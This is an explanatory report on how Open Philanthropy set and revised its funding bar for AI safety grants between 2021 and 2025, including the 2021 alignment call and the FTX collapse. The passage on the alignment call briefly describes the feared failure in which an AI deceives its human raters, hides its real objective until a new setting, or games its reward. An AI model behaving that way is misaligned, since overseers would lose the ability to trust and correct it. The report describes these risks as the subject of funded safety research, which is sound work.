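# Open Philanthropy's grantmaking bar for AI safety, 2021 to 2025

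## How Open Philanthropy makes grants and what its bar means

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation and one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI. Since 2015 it has funded AI safety research, AI policy work, and courses and fellowships that bring new people into the field. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its AI grants are part of its global catastrophic risks portfolio, which also covers pandemics and was called "Longtermism" until 2023. A second portfolio, global health and wellbeing, covers causes ranging from malaria nets to farm animal welfare, and the two compete for the same donors' money.

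At different times between 2021 and 2025, Open Philanthropy's staff attributed their level of spending on AI safety to a lack of projects worth funding, a lack of money, or a lack of people to find and assess grants. To judge these explanations, readers need to know who controls the money and what staff mean when they say that a grant falls below "the bar".

### Who pays and who decides

Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their private foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists the board as Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an account of a conversation with Tuna, so Open Philanthropy finds and assesses the grants. Other donors matter more than they used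 to, but their share was still only about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, according to Berger (2025) in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

Formally, Open Philanthropy only recommends grants. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that the organisation is not a foundation and does not ultimately control where Tuna and Moskovitz's wealth goes. But the donors who receive the recommendations also help govern the company that employs the grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* shows that Tuna chairs the company's board and Moskovitz sits on it, along with Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, the head of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew.

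Tuna and Moskovitz's scrutiny of individual grants has varied over time. In the very early days, approval meant an email to Tuna. Open Philanthropy later adopted what it called the "50/40/10 rule" for program officers, the staff who run grantmaking in one area. Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the head of the organisation, had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of each officer's grantmaking. Most of the remainder had to pass a looser test. Coefficient Giving says that an investigator now writes up the case for a grant and the relevant senior staff sign off on it, while certain senior program staff have a small pool for "discretionary" grants that skip the standard approval. Tuna and Moskovitz have become more involved again. Berger warned in March 2024 that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input.

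The division of money between the two portfolios is a higher-level decision. Staff make a recommendation, but Tuna and Moskovitz decide. Through 2022, roughly 70% of the total went to global health and wellbeing and 30% to the longtermist side, according to Berger in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. If the longtermist portfolio gets a small share, an AI safety team can have a small budget even when its proposals are excellent.

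The couple plan to give away virtually all of their wealth within their lifetimes, and Berger noted that the 2022 stock market fall had not changed the plan. Good Ventures has a finite amount of money and its founders intend to give it all away, so a dollar it doesn't grant this year will still go to some grant in a later one. Open Philanthropy can therefore have billions of dollars available and still have good reason to refuse a decent proposal, because it expects the same dollar to do more good somewhere else or a few years later.

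### The bar

The bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which the organisation will make a grant. Expected value is weighted by the chance of success, so a grant that is unlikely to succeed can meet the bar if success would do enough good. To see where such a number comes from, suppose a funder receives five proposals and can score each by how much good it does per dollar, in some common unit.

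| Proposal | Cost | Value per dollar | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | 10 | $2 million |
| B | $3 million | 8 | $5 million |
| C | $3 million | 5 | $8 million |
| D | $2 million | 4 | $10 million |
| E | $4 million | 2 | $14 million |

With a budget of $10 million, the funder works down the list and runs out of money after funding D. D is the marginal grant, the weakest one that still gets funded, and the bar is 4. The funder turns E away, even though it would do some good.

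If the budget halves to $5 million, the funder can take only A and B, and the bar rises from 4 to 8. The funder now rejects C and D, though they are exactly as good as before. The bar can also rise without a budget cut. If the budget is still $10 million but the funder receives a new proposal, F, that costs $2 million and is worth 6 per dollar, it takes A, B, F and C and rejects D, and the bar rises from 4 to 5.

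With a larger budget of $14 million, the funder could pay for everything on the original list, and the bar would fall to 2. But if it expects proposals worth 3 next year, it does better to reject E and keep the $4 million. So the bar depends on both the current proposals and what the funder thinks its money will buy later.

The same logic applies across causes. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger described the aim of equalising marginal returns by moving money towards the funds where it does more good, until an extra dollar does about as much good in any of them.

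Grantmaking in practice is messier than funding grants in order from a single ranked list. Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, wrote that GiveWell comes much closer to that approach than their own global health side, which gives each program an annual budget and largely defers to the program's staff within it. About 75% of the in-house global health and wellbeing spending they projected for 2024 came from budgets already promised to program officers. The bar mattered most when they were deciding whether to start a new program, and they expected some grants to go through that leadership would place below the bar. When the organisation announces a higher bar, it can therefore take years to affect spending from budgets that were settled under the old one.

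### The published figure in global health

In global health and wellbeing, the bar is a number. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* explains that the organisation first used cash transfers to people in extreme poverty as its bar, asking whether a grant would do more good than giving those people the money directly. It later moved to a scale that covers both income and health.

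The unit on this scale is the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Open Philanthropy assumes that a given percentage rise in income is worth the same to anyone, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year. Its *Glossary of Terms* values one healthy year of life at $100,000. A bar of "2,000x" means that each dollar spent must do as much good as giving $2,000 to the person earning $50,000. That is equivalent to saving a healthy life-year for about $50 ($100,000 divided by 2,000), or to raising four people's incomes by 1% for a year with one dollar (1% of $50,000 is $500, and four times that is $2,000). A grant at this bar must do 20 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to someone living on $500 a year.

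The number has changed for much the same reasons as in the invented example. It was roughly 1,100x to 1,200x in July 2022, and by October 2023 Open Philanthropy had raised it to slightly over 2,000x. Berger and Oehlsen gave three causes. The first was that available assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. The second was that the organisation planned to spend less on global health than it had expected, partly because its opportunities in catastrophic risks had grown. Both meant a smaller budget. The third was that a search for better causes since 2019 had found programs with higher returns, which pushed weaker grants down the list, as proposal F did in the example.

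Good Ventures' assets rose by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, but the bar fell only from about 2,100x to about 2,000x in Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), in part because staff kept finding better things to fund. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) lowered the bar to about 1,000x, or $100 per healthy life-year. This was mainly because the organisation had come to expect much more future giving from Good Ventures and others, though it acknowledged that this money might never arrive. The $50 figure therefore applies from 2023 to mid-2026.

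These numbers are less precise than they look. Coefficient Giving compared its estimates with GiveWell's on a sample of grants in 2025. The two sets nearly agreed for GiveWell's grants, but for Coefficient Giving's own grants, many of them bets on policy or research, its estimates of cost-effectiveness were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's. That gap is larger than the total rise in the bar after 2022.

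The organisation has published no such figure for AI safety. Trials provide a basis for estimating how many deaths a bed net programme averts, whereas a grant for AI safety research is meant to lower the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative in areas like this, so staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and putting candidates in order ("stack ranking"). In the Open Philanthropy glossary, the word "bar" applies only to global health and wellbeing, and grants on catastrophic risks instead have a rank from tier 1 down to tier 5.

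Open Philanthropy's staff talk about a bar for AI safety grants, and about raising it. They mean a cut-off in a ranking based on judgement. A ranking can show that one grant is better than another, but not how much good the lowest-ranked grant above the cut-off does, or whether a rejected project missed narrowly or by a factor of ten. Outsiders have no standard for checking a claim that an AI safety project fell below the bar.

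### What can hold spending back

A limit on spending "binds" when loosening it slightly would lead to more good grants. The five proposals, again with a $10 million budget, help distinguish the possible limits.

Suppose first that money is the main constraint. The staff have read all five proposals and know what each is worth, but they refuse E because the budget has run out. If the budget falls, they refuse D and C as well. The signs of this constraint are that the funder turns down work it considers good and that its bar rises. Refusals alone are weak evidence that money is short. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving expected to keep declining good proposals to prioritise its most important bets, even though it was committing money faster than ever and named staff time as its main constraint.

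When there is a shortage of projects, by contrast, the staff have read every application and funded everything that clears the bar, and they still have money and time to look for more. More money would not lead to more grants, and neither would more staff if they only read applications. AI safety was in something like this position when Open Philanthropy began to fund it. The Coefficient Giving letter describes a lack of both talented people and clarity about what would help.

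If grantmakers' time is the limit, staff can assess only some of the proposals they receive. Say they can assess three of the five and happen to pick A, C and E. They fund A and C, reject E, and end the year with $5 million unspent. They never assess B, although it is better than C. Proposals queue, public calls for applications close early, and grants that would probably have been good are never considered. Open Philanthropy estimated that a typical investigation took one to three months, so the number of grantmakers limited how many proposals it could assess.

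Outsiders can easily confuse a shortage of projects with a shortage of grantmakers, because both leave money unspent. Distinguishing them requires knowing how many proposals are unread, which annual totals don't show and only the funder can see.

When a well-regarded group is short of funds, that alone doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy's grantmaking is limited by money or by staff. In a discussion under his post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), one of the organisation's lead grantmakers on AI, listed possible reasons for such a shortage. The group may be holding out for other donors so as not to depend on one. It may be able to use more money productively, but not above the organisation's bar. It may have grown since its last grant, and nobody has had time to examine its new claim, or it may be waiting in the queue for renewal. Falling below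 the bar suggests a limit on money, and an unexamined claim or a wait for renewal suggests a limit on staff, but wanting several donors suggests neither.

A fourth possibility is that the funder, or the donors behind it, do not think the work deserves more money. The budget may stay low even with enough money, proposals and staff, because someone with authority over it is unimpressed by past results or no longer wants to be in the field, as when Good Ventures withdrew from some causes. In this case, people explain the low budget by citing disappointing returns or priorities, and hiring more grantmakers or receiving more applications would not by itself change their minds.

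In AI safety, the claim that "there are not enough good projects" always means that too few projects clear some bar. If that bar is a judgement with no number attached, the claim can reflect either a real shortage or the speaker's low opinion of the field. Distinguishing the two requires evidence beyond the funder's own ranking, such as other experienced funders backing the same work, or the funder later deciding that it had judged wrongly.

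### Why the limits are hard to separate

Much grantmaking consists of answering applications, but staff can also create projects by spotting a missing organisation, recruiting someone to found it and helping with the first plans. According to the Coefficient Giving letter, many of Open Philanthropy's best grants came about this way, with nothing to fund until staff had found a founder and an eventual grant that was far above the bar. The method is slow, and Muehlhauser wrote that it takes far more staff time per dollar than applications or renewals do. A funder may therefore see few good projects partly because it has too few grantmakers to help create them.

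The funder can also choose how closely to investigate each proposal. If the staff in the example had spent half as long on each one, they could have read all five and found B. Coefficient Giving made a similar change in 2026, when it shortened investigations and reduced the number of people who had to sign off. Less scrutiny raises the risk of funding something weak, or of missing a problem that another month of investigation would have revealed. Whether a funder has too few staff therefore depends on how carefully it investigates, much as whether it has too few projects depends on its bar.

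A funder can also give more without using much more staff time, if it has a suitable place to send the money. When Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, one attraction was that GiveWell would do the evaluation and Coefficient Giving's own administrative burden would stay small. In AI safety, according to Muehlhauser, most of the available capital has to pass through a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects. A funder in that position can still make larger grants to groups it already knows, which moves more money per hour of staff time but does little for groups it doesn't know yet.

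The money available in one year also affects the projects available in the next. Organisations need time to draw up bigger plans and hire for them, which Coefficient Giving gave as a reason for spending before the new donors had arrived. When money is tight, groups that expect a refusal have little reason to prepare larger budgets, and people who might have started new groups take jobs elsewhere, so there can be too few projects to fund later.

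## More money than fundable projects, up to 2021

Up to 2021, Open Philanthropy's staff described AI safety as a field with too little to fund. In the review of 2022, published in 2023, Berger wrote that longtermist spending had historically been "limited mostly by the size and number of opportunities for productive grantmaking". The longtermist portfolio, which made up about 30% of the organisation's funding through 2022, included AI safety, biosecurity and grants to bring people into longtermist work.

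Berger had not run the portfolio he was summarizing. As co-chief executive from June 2021, he oversaw global health and wellbeing, while Karnofsky oversaw the longtermist side. Berger also did not separate AI from biosecurity or explain why opportunities had been scarce. Few people may have wanted to do the work, or staff may not have found those who did. Staff statements from the time are more specific.

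### Few people and unclear goals

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described the shortage in an interview with the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, released in January 2021 (*Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*). She said that the longtermist side had chosen causes with "only like 10 people working on them", and that most of its effort went into convincing potential grantees that the problems were reasonable to work on. Her colleagues in global health could start from a list of hundreds of causes, such as air pollution in India, and calculate how many lives each would improve per dollar.

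She used the number ten figuratively, and her example came from biosecurity rather than AI. Still, she was describing a funder that had to persuade people to enter a field before it could fund them. That takes staff time, so a larger staff might have persuaded more people.

A further difficulty in AI policy was that "relatively few people who work on AI governance share our focus", as Muehlhauser wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (December 2020). AI governance covers the norms, laws and institutions that affect what comes of AI. His team focused on "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought the lack of interest was understandable, since the subject was speculative and lay beyond most organisations' planning horizons.

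Even with more people, Muehlhauser's team often didn't know what to ask them to do. For example, tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might raise the risk by giving an advantage to developers in countries with lower safety standards. Staff could not tell whether achieving a goal would be good or bad, a problem Muehlhauser called "sign uncertainty".

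His arithmetic shows why this matters for a bar. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so the expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the grant is just as likely to succeed, but its expected benefit falls to 10 units (40 minus 30), at $100,000 each.

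Muehlhauser wrote that uncertainty about whether a goal was desirable was often enough to put it below the organisation's threshold. He pointed readers to the "100x bar", the old global health standard based on cash transfers to very poor people, but did not score any AI grant by that standard. An advocacy group campaigning for AI regulation could therefore be competent, cheap and likely to succeed, and still fall below the bar because staff were unsure whether they wanted it to succeed. More applications of this kind would not have eased the shortage of fundable projects.

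The team responded by funding research into which goals were worth pursuing, training and advice for governments, and efforts to bring talented people into the field. Muehlhauser said the team had no concrete list of goals because its expectations were still changing so much. It did not require grantees to share its concern about transformative AI, as long as the work had a decent chance of helping, so it could consider grantees beyond the small number of people who shared its focus.

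Open Philanthropy was willing to fund projects with a low chance of success, accepting many failures in return for one very large success, but it needed a reason to think that success would be good. Muehlhauser's example of such a success in philanthropy was a task force on Soviet nuclear weapons that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991. Its report impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced the law that set up a programme to secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

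### No stated target for AI safety

None of these statements gives an amount that Open Philanthropy planned to spend on AI safety but didn't. Muehlhauser listed the AI governance grants made so far but gave no budget for them. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger gave one expected total for 2021 that combined AI with biosecurity, criminal justice, farm animals, science, effective altruism and GiveWell's charities. Open Philanthropy had expected to recommend over $200 million across these areas and recommended over $400 million.

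Most of the excess was unrelated to AI. Support for GiveWell's recommendations rose from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021, which left somewhat more than $100 million for all other causes. The AI grants that Karnofsky and Berger highlighted included continued support for two policy research centres, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and major grants to Redwood Research, which works on alignment, and to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

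There is good evidence that staff thought a lack of opportunities limited their AI spending, but these statements contain no evidence that spending fell below an intended level.

Cotra said that by 2018 or early 2019 Open Philanthropy hoped to expand to "peak giving", the level required by Tuna and Moskovitz's plan to give away their fortune. It wanted to know which causes should receive most of the growth, which was one reason for her long study of when transformative AI might arrive. Until then, it had relied on a 2016 judgement by Karnofsky, based on talks with technical advisers, that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

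### The last dollar

A funder with more money than good projects has to decide when to fund a weaker project and when to save the money. Open Philanthropy decided by estimating how much good its "last dollar" would do, meaning the dollar spent on the least cost-effective thing its longtermist side would ever fund. A grant made today should do more good per dollar than that.

Cotra described in the 80,000 Hours interview how she and her colleagues had tried to quantify this. They asked whether the longtermist side could spend all of the money if it received it. They were already fairly confident that the global health side could spend the whole sum on things that seemed broadly good. For the longtermist side, they looked for something that could absorb billions of dollars and chose general research and development to speed up the response to new pathogens. They estimated the programme's cost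 and how much it would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and then divided the cost by the reduction.

The result was about $200 trillion "per world saved", a rate equivalent to paying $20 billion to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Cotra thought this was quite good value, because $200 trillion is less than two years of the world's economic output.

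At that rate, $10 million should reduce the risk by one in 20 million. Suppose a proposed AI safety project costs $10 million and would reduce the risk by one in 100 million. The project would do some good, and it may be the best available this year. But the funder would get five times as much risk reduction by saving the money and later spending it on pathogen research, so it should refuse the project.

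The argument for saving depends on the money keeping its value, the later opportunity still being there, and the catastrophe not coming first. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 leaves most of the probability for later years, when saved money would still be useful. Someone who expected transformative AI within five years would have much less reason to save for a last dollar spent decades later.

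Cotra and her colleagues meant their figure to be conservative, and they believed work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time than pathogen research. The figure was a floor for longtermist spending in general rather than a bar for AI safety. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held the week after the interview came out, Cotra (2021) wrote that she was still thinking about AI threat models and how much risk reduction the "last long-termist dollar" could be expected to buy.

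A bar of $200 trillion per world saved would have been very easy for AI grants to clear. A reviewer applying it would reject a $10 million safety project only if they thought its chance of preventing catastrophe was below one in 20 million. People sympathetic to longtermism who discussed the question online in late 2021 tended to give much stricter prices for the same 0.01 points, with rough guesses from about $100 million to $1 billion. The published floor was too low to explain any trouble Open Philanthropy had finding AI projects to fund. Its staff must have been using a higher bar, doubting that the projects would help at all, or running out of time to look for them.

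The floor also favours longtermist work only for people who give weight to future generations. In a world of 8 billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $25,000 each. Donors then expected to save a life for roughly $5,000, a fifth as much, through the best global health charities. The same donors funded both portfolios, so moving money to longtermist work made sense only if they gave weight to future generations or could fund AI projects much more cost-effective than the floor.

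All of these numbers are rough estimates. No one can observe a change of one in 20 million in the chance of a catastrophe, and in 2021 few people had spent long studying what large sums of money could do about AI. It was reasonable to expect diminishing returns to spending, but how steeply they would fall was mostly guesswork.

### Money and people in the wider movement

Like Open Philanthropy, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours thought there was more money than ways to use it. He made a similar comparison in 2021 for effective altruism, the movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. After his update, estimates of the funds available to the movement were about $50 billion. He argued that a lack of people able to build and run large new institutions limited spending on existential risks.

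Others disagreed about whether money or talent was scarcer. Some thought the longtermist part of the movement had far more talent than money, and that new donors would eventually fund it. Comparing the total money with the number of people can't settle this. A few billionaires may hold most of the money, and how much of it can be spent depends on their decisions and share prices. The number of people in the movement is also a poor guide to how many could found a research institute.

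A more useful test came up in arguments over whether small donors still mattered. To show that money was short, someone would have to identify longtermist organisations that lacked funds, show that more money would let them do more or better work, and explain why the existing large donors could not supply it. Todd's claim about institution-builders can be tested in a similar way, and it was wrong if competent founders were being turned away for lack of money.

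Karnofsky also discussed "money pits", cost-effective ways to spend a lot of money, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* in August 2021. A money pit would save staff time, but it would not solve the shortage Cotra and Muehlhauser had described, of people who wanted to work on the problem and of worthwhile goals to give them.

### The 2021 call for alignment projects

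In the autumn of 2021, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited anyone, whether at a university, at a company or working alone, to propose research on deep learning systems, which are built from large neural networks. Open Philanthropy defined alignment as the problem of building AI systems that surpass their designers and still reliably try to do what those designers intended. Asya Bergal posted the call on the web forum LessWrong on October 28 (abergal 2021, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*).

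Bergal and her colleague Nick Beckstead feared that developers might train a powerful system by having people rate its behaviour, even though some behaviour is too complicated for people to rate well. The system might learn to deceive its raters. It might also behave well throughout training and then pursue a different objective in a new setting, either because it had learned the wrong objective by accident or because it had been hiding its real one. Bergal and Beckstead asked for work in four research directions and accepted a few projects outside them.

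| Research direction | Work that the funder wanted | Recipients named in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Measurements of failures such as gaming the reward, and of how they change as systems improve | 2 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | Better training signals for tasks that people find hard to judge | 7 |
| Interpretability | Explanations of how neural networks work inside | 6 |
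| Truthful and honest AI | Systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe | 7 |
| Other | Projects outside the four directions | 2 |

Applicants could normally ask for up to $1 million over at most two years, though an early draft had set the limit at $750,000. They had to submit a project description of two to five pages, a budget and an explanation of how success would reduce the risk of AI taking power from humanity. Open Philanthropy extended the January 10, 2022 deadline by a week. Its staff planned to narrow down the applications by late February and make final decisions by late March. They would not renew the grants, but they might invite the best grantees to apply for something larger.

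Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports $14,459,002 in funding in April 2022 and lists 24 recipients. If that list is complete, the average grant was about $600,000. Twenty of the recipients are listed with an institution, nearly always a university. David Bau of Northeastern University, one of those working on interpretability, later received another $562,128 over two years.

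The total has since risen. Open Philanthropy later gave it as $15,700,072, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives $16,604,737 after an update in May 2025. The later list still has 24 names, but four university researchers have replaced the four people with no listed institution. The original figure is therefore best read as "roughly $15 million".

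Within three months of a public announcement, two dozen researchers had sent in proposals that Open Philanthropy thought worth funding. This is evidence against the bleakest view of the field, that almost nobody wanted to do this work. Open Philanthropy's staff may already have known some of the researchers, but most held academic posts, and the funder did not have to found an organisation for any of them.

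The supply of fundable projects is much harder to estimate, because the award page lists only the winners. If 30 people applied, the call came close to exhausting the field. If 400 applied, either most proposals were weak or the staff turned away a lot of good work. Open Philanthropy also didn't announce a total budget, so there is no way to tell whether the awards fell short of one. Only two recipients worked on measuring and forecasting risks, which may mean that few people proposed such work or that the staff judged it more strictly.

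The call's design also limited what it could reveal. A two-year grant with no renewal suits a professor who wants to pay students and buy computing time. It is much less attractive to someone thinking of leaving a job to start a research organisation, the kind of person Todd thought was missing.

The call came to about 2% of what Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022, a small amount for a funder that expected to give away billions. Spending $100 million a year on grants of this average size would take about 165 of them, and staff would also have to read all the rejected proposals. Open Philanthropy could use calls like this to find good researchers, but it could not spend very large sums through them without many more staff.

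### The plan to double giving

In their review of 2021, Karnofsky and Berger said they aimed to "roughly double the amount we recommend" in 2022, from about $400 million to roughly $800 million, and to triple it to about $1.2 billion by 2025. To match this growth, they planned to hire more than 30 people in 2022 and over 100 within four years. They had made 27 full-time hires since the previous review.

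These targets covered the whole organisation, and global health could have met most of the first one. The tentative plan for 2022 included $500 million for GiveWell's recommendations, $200 million more than in 2021, and $150 million for the Regranting Challenge, which funded outstanding programmes at other foundations. If all of that counted towards 2022, the two items would account for about $350 million of the $400 million increase. Both relied on other organisations to choose the final recipients. The plan to double giving is therefore weak evidence that anyone had found many new AI safety projects.

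For AI safety, the more telling change was in how staff looked for grants. Karnofsky and Berger wrote that they had found most of their grants through "proactive searching and networking". In 2021 they added several open programmes, including scholarships, support for student organisers and grants to academics developing courses. They hoped these would "unearth strong opportunities we wouldn't have found otherwise", which implies they thought their own searches were missing good projects.

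Berger reported that in 2022 the longtermist side used open calls to identify hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects. He also wrote that its fields had matured over the past few years and could productively absorb more money. Better searching and a growing field would both produce more applications, and he doesn't say how much each contributed. The longtermist side became able to use more money in the same year that Open Philanthropy's assets fell by almost half and it gave up its growth targets.

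## The 2022 losses and the pause on new grants

Berger and Favaloro (2022) reported in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* that the money available to Open Philanthropy had fallen by about 40% between the end of 2021 and July 2022. By December, the drop had reached almost half. Assets then recovered to about 67% of their end-2021 level by October 2023 and 75% by March 2024.

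Berger wrote that Meta's share price caused much of the fall, "but by no means all" of it. In a November 2022 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky pointed out that public estimates of Tuna and Moskovitz's wealth left out money they had already put into foundations, and that Meta was a smaller part of their portfolio than some people assumed. Anyone judging the couple's remaining resources from the news would therefore probably have guessed too low.

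### Lower assets and higher giving

The clearest cut was to GiveWell's charities. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give them $500 million in both 2022 and 2023, though staff had said in the November 2021 announcement that they might change the amount if their available assets changed materially. Open Philanthropy gave $350 million in 2022, which was still $50 million more than the year before. GiveWell (2022) expected its other donors to give less too. Berger felt partly responsible for the resulting gap because he thought news of the $500 million plan had led some donors to hold back.

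Berger and his colleague Peter Favaloro explained why a loss of assets should reduce GiveWell's funding more than that of most grantees. In their example, the first $10 million given to a bed net charity does 1,100 units of good per dollar and the next $10 million does 1,000, because the charity can expand to a place with slightly less malaria. A charity researching malaria treatments does 2,000 units per dollar with its first $10 million but only 500 with the next, because there may not be enough specialists to hire. If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050, the bed net charity loses its second $10 million, while the research charity loses nothing because its second $10 million was already below the bar.

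AI safety is more like the research charity, so a fall in assets need not reduce AI grants much. Berger reported that Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking expanded significantly in 2022.

Total giving also rose, from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022. It fell short of the target of about $800 million by roughly $150 million, the amount Open Philanthropy had cut from its plan for GiveWell. These totals are therefore no evidence that the stock market fall had reduced AI safety spending by the end of 2022.

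Giving could grow while assets shrank because Open Philanthropy had been spending little relative to its assets. Berger and Favaloro's rough model suggested that each year it spend 8% to 10% of the remaining assets meant for work like that of GiveWell's charities. Suppose a funder with $20 billion wants to eventually give 8% a year, or $1.6 billion, but gives only $400 million because its programmes are still growing. If its assets fall to $10 billion, its long-run target halves to $800 million, but it can still raise this year's giving to $650 million.

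The bar can rise in the same year because the funder now has less to spend over its lifetime. It also rose because GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million of work that was eight or more times as cost-effective as cash transfers, when Open Philanthropy had expected about $430 million. The global health bar roughly doubled, while global health spending for 2022 was due to set a record both in dollars and as a share of assets.

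In the review of 2022, Berger expected to recommend over $700 million in grants in 2023 and no longer gave a definite goal for 2024 or 2025.

### The FTX Future Fund

A second large funder of AI safety, the FTX Future Fund, launched on February 28, 2022, while Open Philanthropy's assets were falling. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and in principle up to $1 billion. Its money came from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund's chief executive was Nick Beckstead, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for alignment projects.

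By mid-2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them and about $20 million, somewhat more than Open Philanthropy awarded through its alignment call.

| How the fund chose | AI grants and investments | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Outside "regrantors" with their own budgets | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 15 | $5 million |
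| The fund's own staff | 1 | $5 million |

The fund gave more than 100 regrantors budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Its staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. Most of the fund's AI grants came through regrantors, which suggests that a funder can find many more small projects by using other people's time and contacts. This doesn't show whether the projects were good, and the fund collapsed soon after the trial was due to end.

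The open call attracted over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69 of them, or about 4%. Many people wanted money for longtermist projects by then, although the call also covered subjects such as economic growth and space governance. The fund was eager to spend but had no plans to repeat the call soon, partly because its staff lacked the capacity to review more applications.

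Bankman-Fried and his associates also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, an AI company. Headline figures of more than $530 million for AI include this investment, so they greatly overstate what FTX gave to safety research.

### What people expected the money to do

The Future Fund affected plans more than its grants alone would suggest. The philosopher MacAskill, who co-founded the effective altruism movement and advised the fund, wrote in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022) that Bankman-Fried was worth $24 billion and intended to give away essentially all of it. MacAskill supposed that the fund might grant $300 million in 2022, perhaps 30% of the movement's giving that year. That would still have been $1.2 billion less than the expected annual return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his business partner Gary Wang.

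MacAskill argued that frugality had become less valuable because so much money appeared to be available. He said people should create projects that could use large sums, even at a lower value per dollar, and funders should sometimes pay to try an idea instead of researching it at length. He also warned against extravagance, told applicants that the bar was still very high, and noted that total funding could fall a lot if FTX crashed, though he expected funding to grow. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, Beckstead (2022) acknowledged that some grantees might be spending more than was optimal and that the fund's money might be contributing.

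Open Philanthropy's staff changed their expectations too. Berger later said that they had been predicting, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. That is more than a hundred times what it had granted by mid-2022.

Berger wrote that FTX's huge commitments had made resources seem more abundant and "lowered our own bar". Under that lower bar, Open Philanthropy funded the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford for people working on catastrophic risks. After FTX collapsed, the grant would no longer have qualified, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner, Effective Ventures, to sell the building. Berger did not think a grant later falling below the bar was a big problem in itself, because a funder with no such grants after its expected funding halves was spending too cautiously before. But he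 regretted the harm to other people's reputations when the purchase became a symbol of hypocrisy.

Before November 2022, Open Philanthropy had set its bar for longtermist grants partly by counting on money that never arrived. Some of the later rise in the bar corrected for that forecast.

### The November pause

FTX collapsed in the second week of November. The Future Fund's leaders resigned together, and Fortune (2022) reported that they believed the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants. Some grantees had already planned around money they had not received, and others faced having to return money.

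Karnofsky posted Open Philanthropy's response on November 10. He said its funds had no exposure to FTX, and he still expected it to spend billions of dollars on longtermist work over the coming decades. But he said it would have to raise its bar for this work because its capital had fallen, it would have many more projects to choose between if FTX stopped giving, and he expected both the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's rate of spending to keep growing. With a higher bar, some projects might get nothing and others might get less than before.

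Karnofsky did not yet know how far the bar would rise. He suspended most new commitments for about a month in AI risk, biosecurity and the programme that brought people into effective altruism. Global health grants were not part of the pause. Open Philanthropy would still:

- honour its existing commitments;
- pay to prevent costly disruption to its core grantees' work;
- consider urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear the new bar, especially small ones.

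Its calls for applications stayed open, but staff would hold off on assessing most of what came in.

According to the post, Open Philanthropy also had no "crisp formalization" of its longtermist bar. Grantmakers had general guidance on which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject. Because this guidance didn't rank the grants they would otherwise make, they couldn't use it to decide which to drop when the available money halved. Staff had recalculated the global health bar by July, but the longtermist guidance still needed revising in November.

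Applications therefore piled up because grantmakers no longer knew what standard to apply, not because Open Philanthropy lacked money, projects or people to assess them.

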